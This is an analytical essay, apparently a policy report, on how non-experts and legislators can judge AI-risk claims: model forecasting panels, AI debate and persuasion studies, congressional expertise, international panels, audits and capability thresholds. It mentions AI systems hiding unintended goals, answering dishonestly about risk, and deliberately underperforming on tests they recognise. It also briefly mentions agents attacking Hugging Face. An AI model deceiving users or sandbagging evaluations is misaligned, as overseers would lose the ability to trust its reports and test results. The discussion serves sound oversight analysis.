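*Scalable Delphi* (2026) reports a wider range of tests, using panels of language models. The panels estimate results on three published hacking benchmarks, where the right answers are known, and their risk estimates can be compared with those of two human panels. They also repeat an earlier expert study of ice sheets, to test whether the method works in another field. Small organisations could afford such a panel and run it again whenever the threat changed.

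However, a model that matches a human panel can still be wrong. One that perfectly imitated the biosecurity experts would also have been years out about the virology test. Organisers could instead give the models hundreds of test questions and use Cooke's method to weight each model by its answers, which would be far cheaper than testing people. The answers would have to be absent from the models' training data, or the test would measure memory.

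### Listening to two AI systems argue

A generalist who doesn't want to adopt an AI system's estimate can ask for arguments and judge them herself. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a less knowledgeable judge decides between them. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie, which would give the honest side an advantage.

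Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the newest large test, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They chose ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of the usual molecules), and wrote pairs of true and false statements about each. Non-expert volunteers first picked the statement they believed. About half began with a false general belief about the subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued, one for each statement, in three short contributions each, and the volunteers chose again. In a comparison condition, volunteers questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the true statement in some cases and the false one in others.

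| What the volunteers did | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Read a debate and decided alone | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Questioned a single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate, then took a group vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |

The gain from 41.3% to 57.6% looks larger than it is, because guessing would score 50%. The percentages imply that about 92 people read a debate and decided alone, and 92 people guessing would do at least as well about 9% of the time. But others read debates in the same way before discussing them in groups, and when Carro and colleagues pooled the two sets, 61.3% of the judgements were correct. That is better than guessing, but still wrong almost four times in ten. Group discussion didn't improve accuracy, but combining independent votes did, and a version that gave some people's votes more weight reached 65.3%.

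Confidence was some guide to accuracy. People who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of the judgements were that confident. A generalist who still feels unsure after hearing both sides should probably take that doubt seriously.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had earlier reported that hearing a debate raised people's accuracy on claims about Covid-19 by 6.9 percentage points. AI judges given invented human profiles were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. Carro and colleagues found much less reason to leave the judging to AI. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered a small open model's from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. When copies of the same model discussed a case, those in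 the minority gave up a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one.

All these experiments used claims with known answers. Carro and colleagues cite earlier work in which debate helped only when the debaters could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could. Debaters may have that advantage on whether a virology test was multiple choice, but nobody has shown that any AI system can determine whether governments would keep control of a superintelligent one. Debate may also work less well as AI systems become more capable and the stakes rise. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) mentions an experiment with four games in which debate was the best method for supervising a more capable system, but every method succeeded less often as that system became stronger.

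### Doing and judging

Debate tests whether AI can help someone judge a claim, which may be different from helping her do a specialist's work. In a randomised trial from early 2026, novices with AI help did not succeed significantly more often in a biology laboratory than novices without it. This result does not rule out a modest benefit, and the trial used models from mid-2025, so newer ones might do better.

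The trial is weak evidence against using AI as an adviser. Growing a virus takes manual skill as well as knowledge, and a chatbot can't detect that someone is holding a pipette wrongly. A generalist judging AI risk only needs to understand why beginners fail and whether better instructions would help. A system that was little use in the lab might explain both very well.

But the novice learns of her mistake when the cells die. If an AI system misleads the generalist about whether AI research will run into diminishing returns, she may hold the false belief for years, and in that respect judging such a question is harder than carrying out a task.

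### When AI is more persuasive than any expert

Performance in argument was one of Goldman's signs of a trustworthy expert, and AI makes that sign much less useful. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people how far they agreed with a British policy proposal, before and after a text conversation with a person or an AI system that argued for it. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research on average, and could win prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. AI also raised more than three times as much for charity as professional fundraisers.

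AI beat human debaters mainly by saying more. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Accuracy hardly mattered, and listeners' sense that their partner had made things up correlated at only 0.05 with the share of claims that were false.

Suppose a human expert convinces a listener 60% of the time when he is right and 30% of the time when he is wrong. Being convinced by him has a likelihood ratio of 2, so if she gave his claim a 10% probability beforehand, she should raise it to 18%. Suppose an AI system convinces her 90% of the time when it is right and 75% of the time when it is wrong. She will feel surer after talking to it than after talking to the expert, but the likelihood ratio is only 1.2, so her probability should rise from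 10% to only 12%.

Supporters of AI advice can reply that the systems in the study had instructions to persuade. A generalist can instead ask for the best case on both sides, or for the three claims that matter most and where to check them. Short answers would remove much of the advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues measured. She could also wait before making up her mind. When the researchers contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. But people presumably forget good arguments as well as bad ones, so she would still need to check the claims.

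### Asking AI whether AI is dangerous

The dispute about AI risk is partly about whether capable systems will pursue goals their developers never intended and hide the fact. Anyone who relies on such a system to settle the dispute assumes that this system isn't doing so. Suppose an honest system would answer "the risk is low" 90% of the time if the risk were low and 20% of the time if it were high. That answer would have a likelihood ratio of 4.5 in favor of low risk. But if a high risk means that systems can't be trusted, the system might give that answer 90% of the time when the risk is high, too. The ratio would then be 1, and the answer would provide no evidence about the risk.

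AI models learn from text that is full of warnings about AI, and might repeat them whether or not they are true. A model's warning may therefore be no more credible than its reassurance, even though a system trying to escape control would have little reason to give a warning.

The objection doesn't rule out every use of AI. A generalist doesn't need to trust a system's motives to check its arithmetic on METR's trend with a calculator, or to look up the page where it claims to have found a result. A good forecasting record gives her only limited reason to trust it about AI risk, because a system with hidden aims could still be accurate about elections and share prices, where it had nothing to gain by misleading anyone. Alexander counts it as an advantage of AI forecasters that they aren't after the user's money, so nobody has to treat them as adversaries. That is reasonable for a question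 about colds, but a user asking about AI risk is partly asking whether to treat the system as an adversary.

Even people who find this far-fetched, because they think today's systems have no aims of their own, still have to consider the companies that build them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers could sway public disputes by choosing which positions their models will argue for. Every developer also has a financial interest in what people believe about AI. A generalist can ask models from rival companies the same question, which would reveal a bias specific to one company's model but not a bias they all share.

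## How legislators and officials decide without the expertise

Members of the US Congress can question AI developers directly, but they often depend on the same companies for help judging the answers. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says congressional aides come to him knowing only that their boss wants to do something about AI. He thinks Congress has too few technically trained people, especially on the right.

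Many of the people who understand the newest systems work for AI companies, whose pay Congress can't match. The companies give briefings that suit their own interests, and they lobby. In 2025 Meta spent $26 million on lobbying and Google $16.5 million, though both lobby about much more than AI. Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million. Outside fellowships place technologists in congressional offices or train the staff already there, but critics say these programmes too often have links to the industry. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, thinks the fellowships are broadly good but asks why Congress doesn't hire the experts itself.

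The New Republic's *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad* argues that Congress gets plenty of advice but lacks the capacity to sort it. In September 2026, more than two dozen members and governors told Axios that they rarely or never used AI, which one House Democrat called absurd. The New Republic counters that nobody expects legislators to have travelled in space before they oversee NASA. That comparison seems right for catastrophic risk, since a person can use a chatbot every day without learning whether its developer could lose control of a later system.

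At a House roundtable in April 2026, members asked about topics from fake pornography to AI's energy use, according to the news agency AP. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether anyone on the panel thought the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, told members he didn't think AI would kill us. He added that the government should seriously fund safety research, because people need to know a lot more about how the models work. Members didn't learn why Atkinson thought AI wouldn't kill us, and if people still need to know a lot more about the models, it is harder to see how he could be sure.

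### September 2026

The alarm in Washington began with Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September. Four days later the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed within hours, as The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reports. On 14 September President Donald Trump called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, he also asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them.

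Trump meant this as a reason for suspicion, but it could equally be a reason to believe them, since people seldom ask for rules that would ruin them unless they are worried. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) describes Republicans who trusted the technology but not the largest companies, and dismissed the warnings as a money grab. Which reading is better depends on the rule, so a legislator has to know which rule the speaker wants before she can tell whether it goes against his interests. A slowdown would probably reduce Anthropic's and OpenAI's sales, while an expensive licence might protect them from smaller rivals.

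OpenAI asked for national safety requirements with standards led by the industry, while Anthropic asked for independent evaluators and a slower pace. Gold and Wu (2026) report in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of talks on a Senate bill, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared the talks would let the industry regulate itself.

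Members of Congress mostly turned to people they already trusted, as Levy would expect. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said the companies could regulate themselves and arranged for their leaders to come to the White House. He warned that a moratorium would lose America's lead over China, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants to ban superintelligent AI, planned a private briefing with Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the attack on Hugging Face, according to Stan's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026). The split only partly followed party lines. Two Republicans, Senator Thom Tillis and Representative Anna Paulina Luna, respectively rejected the word "hoax" and called for a special session on AI.

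Legislators can hear an accurate statistic described inaccurately. On TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said the median AI researcher in the AI Impacts survey saw about a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all". The survey question also covered permanent and severe disempowerment, which people could survive. A viewer could have discovered this by looking up the question, but a legislator with a dozen other bills to read probably wouldn't look it up.

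### Congress after the election

In November, Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In an exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice. But on 4 December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas could become law.

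Congress also divides its work by subject, which makes AI awkward to handle because different committees cover its effects on national security, jobs, energy and consumer protection. Some Democrats favoured a special committee for AI, but incoming committee leaders lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdictions. More than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. They plan to assess the causes of AI incidents quickly by using their contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies, though they will still need to decide which contacts to believe.

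Legislators can draw on other people's judgement in more organised ways. They can employ their own advisers, rely on an international scientific assessment, have auditors or government institutes do the testing, or write a rule that takes effect when AI reaches a set level of measured ability.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to advise it on science and technology. Committee chairs requested studies, and a board of a dozen legislators, split evenly between the parties, approved them. The OTA produced about 750 reports in 23 years. Its staff mostly gathered and analysed existing evidence, explained what remained uncertain and set out the options without choosing one.

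In 1980 Congress was considering a bill to make manufacturers put chemical markers, called taggants, in explosives so that police could trace a bomb. The manufacturers said this would be expensive and wouldn't work. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) found that taggants could help the police but raised real concerns about safety and cost, and it listed the advantages and disadvantages of several policies. Congress decided against the requirement, as the manufacturers wanted, but it hadn't had to rely on them for the evidence.

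The OTA could also help Congress oppose the president. In 1983 Ronald Reagan's administration wanted to use lie detectors more widely to find people who leaked secrets. The OTA reported that the machines could detect physical signs of stress but couldn't reliably distinguish lying from other causes of anxiety. Congress temporarily stopped the expansion, and later used the same findings when it restricted private employers' use of the machines.

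In a 1990 survey of congressional staff, half called the OTA very useful and none called it "not useful". Congress nevertheless stopped funding it in 1995, when the new Republican majority under Newt Gingrich was cutting the government. The survey doesn't show that the reports were right, and staff may have liked the OTA because it supported decisions they had already made. But the taggant and lie detector cases suggest that outsiders can make better use of evidence when someone without a stake in the outcome has sorted it for them.

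The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, took over part of the work. In 2019 it set up a science and technology team, which has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kosar calls the team "better than nothing" but not a full replacement.

In October 2026 five House members, four Democrats and the Republican Jay Obernolte, introduced a bill to revive the OTA under a new name. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office* reports that the office would have to answer members' questions within 14 days and balance its major studies between the two parties' requests. FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* reports that the bill specifies no funding and that the most recent request was for $6 million. The old OTA cost $22 million a year when it closed, about $45 million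 in today's money. Zach Graves, a colleague of Hammond's, thinks an equivalent would now need nearly $100 million.

Germany, which kept its equivalent of the OTA, had a parliamentary study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT appeared. Supporters of such an office can cite this when critics object that careful studies take too long for models that change every few months. Access to evidence is a greater difficulty. The OTA could question explosives makers, police and weapons engineers, who each knew part of the answer, but much of the evidence about a new AI model belongs to one company.

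Balancing requests between the parties would make it harder for either to capture the office, but members would still have to decide what to ask. A committee that asks how America can stay ahead of China will get a different report from one that asks whether developers could lose control of their systems. Members would also have to choose among the options, as they did with the taggants.

### International scientific assessments

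Smaller countries can't easily afford a team of AI specialists, and even most rich ones lack the expertise to assess the newest models. An international report lets them share the work. After hosting a summit on AI safety in 2023, the UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead the International AI Safety Report. The interim version, DSIT's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), synthesises existing research, and Bengio, as chair, had ultimate responsibility for it. According to the UK government (2025), the writers followed principles that he and an expert advisory panel had agreed on, and staff at the UK's AI safety institute organised the work.

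The report describes the range of expert opinion instead of averaging it. The January 2025 edition says that some experts consider it implausible that people will lose control of AI, some consider it likely, and others consider the risk modest but serious enough to deserve attention. This describes the field accurately, but a minister who reads it still has to choose between the experts.

The same edition describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act before the evidence is strong may choose useless or unnecessary measures, but if they wait, the evidence may arrive too late for any measure to work. Better research can shorten the wait, but for some dangers there would be no conclusive evidence until the harm had happened.

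In June 2026, the US government imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It lifted the controls at the end of the month. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that members of both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the controls. The quick reversal limited the harm the controls could do if they were a mistake, but it doesn't show whether they were.

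The United Nations now has its own scientific panel, with 40 members from 37 countries serving three-year terms. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair it. *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published on 1 July, also describes the evidence dilemma. An official who reads both reports shouldn't count them as two independent opinions, because Bengio led the work on one and co-chairs the panel behind the other.

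The UN panel deals with disagreement more cautiously. Ressa told reporters that it included only findings with broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), though members didn't have to endorse every point. Such a rule tends to leave out disputed claims, including most claims about how likely a catastrophe is. The panel's summary says the gap between AI's abilities and people's methods of managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but gives no probability.

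Claims that the panel agrees on deserve more weight because its members include people from the United States, China and Russia. They broadly agreed that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems. A legislator still has to decide how worried to be, because that finding is compatible with a risk of 0.1% or 30%.

Critics fear that international bodies will lead to rules that favour other countries. In January 2026 the White House's science director, Michael Kratsios, told the House that the administration was resisting global AI governance at the UN (Lima-Strong, 2026, *Transcript*). The panel answers that it describes evidence and doesn't prescribe policy. That distinction is fair, but choosing which risks to describe can also influence policy.

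The speed of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is harder to defend. The panel published its report on 1 July, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face later that month. The next annual report is planned for May 2027. The panel's *Preliminary Report* page promises shorter briefs on fast-moving subjects in the meantime, which should help if the members can agree on them quickly enough.

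### Auditors and government testers

Scientific reports describe AI in general, but an official may have to decide whether a company can release a particular model next week. She can have someone test it. California passed a law in 2025 that makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but doesn't require an outside audit. Three bills before Congress in December 2026 would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to organise the testing, and would let the government block dangerous models. The table is based on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

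| Bill | Who would test the models | Distinctive rule |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Companies need approval before each release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

Meanwhile the White House was relying on a voluntary accord that the heads of six technology companies had signed in September. Its SI Force, a group overseeing advanced AI, told developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

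Audits would at least give officials evidence that the developer hadn't selected. The UN panel says government experts now mostly receive whatever test data developers choose to share, and it contrasts this with the independent assessment of medicines and aircraft. But even in aviation, the US regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

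An auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to please it. There is good evidence that governments can reduce this problem. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally picked and paid their own pollution auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors falsely passed far fewer factories, and the factories polluted less.

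These reforms may be harder to apply to AI. Many people can measure smoke from a chimney, but few can test a frontier model, and some of those few used to work for its developer or hope to later. Government evaluators don't depend on a company's fees, but they might still grow close to the company's employees they work with. The UK exempted its AI Security Institute from the usual limits on civil service pay so that it could compete for people who can test these models.

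The main US testing centre is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes a spending package that allowed it up to $10 million, less than half of what Meta spent on lobbying in 2025. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that a bill House Republicans hoped to pass before the new Congress met on 3 January 2027 would give the centre $100 million a year for three years. More money would let CAISI hire more testers, but money alone couldn't make companies hand over their models.

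Officials still have to use their own judgement after testing, even when the testers are honest. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and an audit flags 80% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones.

| | Dangerous | Safe | Share that is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models the audit flags | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| Models the audit passes | 4 | 882 | 0.5% |

The Commerce Secretary would have to decide whether to block a flagged model that is probably safe. If she blocked every flagged model, she would stop about six safe ones for each dangerous one. That may be worth it if the possible harm is great enough, but no auditor can tell her how many useful products to give up to prevent one disaster. The original FRONTIER Act would let her suspend development when a company's actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk", and she would have to decide what counts as imminent.

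### Rules that wait for a measured ability

Legislators who disagree about what AI will be able to do may still agree on how to respond if it gains a particular ability. For example, a law could require laboratories to tighten their security once an AI model matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Legislators who expect that in 2027 and those who expect it in 2050 can both vote for the law, since it imposes little burden until then.

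The virology test that AI passed years before most experts expected is a good argument for this approach. A law tied to the date they expected would have taken effect years late. One tied to the test result could have taken effect on time, but only if somebody had run the test promptly and told the government.

AI companies already use thresholds of this kind to decide when to restrict a model. The UN panel points out that each company sets its own thresholds and that nobody outside the company has to check the results. That makes it easy for a company to choose a threshold it doesn't expect to reach soon, or to revise one that has become inconvenient. A public threshold would be harder to change, though companies would lobby over where to set it.

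Legislators must also set the threshold low enough to leave time to respond. If *D* is the ability they think would be dangerous, *L* the time they need to respond, and *d* the time AI takes to double its ability, the rule should take effect at

*D* / 2^(*L*/*d*).

Suppose legislators and officials think the danger starts when AI can complete software tasks that take a person a working month, or 167 hours. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks AI can complete doubled every four to seven months.

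| Time needed to respond | Threshold if doubling takes 7 months | Threshold if doubling takes 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 151 hours | 140 hours |
| 6 months | 92 hours | 59 hours |
| 18 months | 28 hours | 7 hours |

Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to come into force, though the Commerce Secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately. On the faster trend, a government that needs 18 months should begin by the time models reach a 7-hour time horizon, which Claude Mythos had passed by May 2026. On the slower trend, it could wait until 28 hours, so it might still have time, but METR couldn't have checked because its tasks can't reliably measure a horizon that long.

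The calculation starts from an assumed dangerous level of AI capability. Specialists can measure how long a task AI can complete, but they disagree about whether the ability to complete a month-long task is dangerous, so legislators have to choose the level themselves. The SAFE AI Act would avoid part of this problem by letting CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve. CAISI would still have to choose the limit, but slower improvement would give people more time whatever the dangerous level turns out to be.

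The measurements may also mislead. The UN panel warns that models may have memorised the answers to a public test, which would make them look more capable than they are. Keeping tests secret helps with this. Models can also sometimes recognise a test, and could deliberately do badly on it. Testers can look for this by checking what happens inside a model as it answers, but if the model is closed, its developer has to give them access.

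A test can pass a dangerous model or fail a harmless one, so a law also has to say who may overrule the result. If no one can, a faulty test might halt a harmless and useful model. If a minister can, the company will bring in experts to tell her the test was faulty, and she will have to decide whether to believe them.
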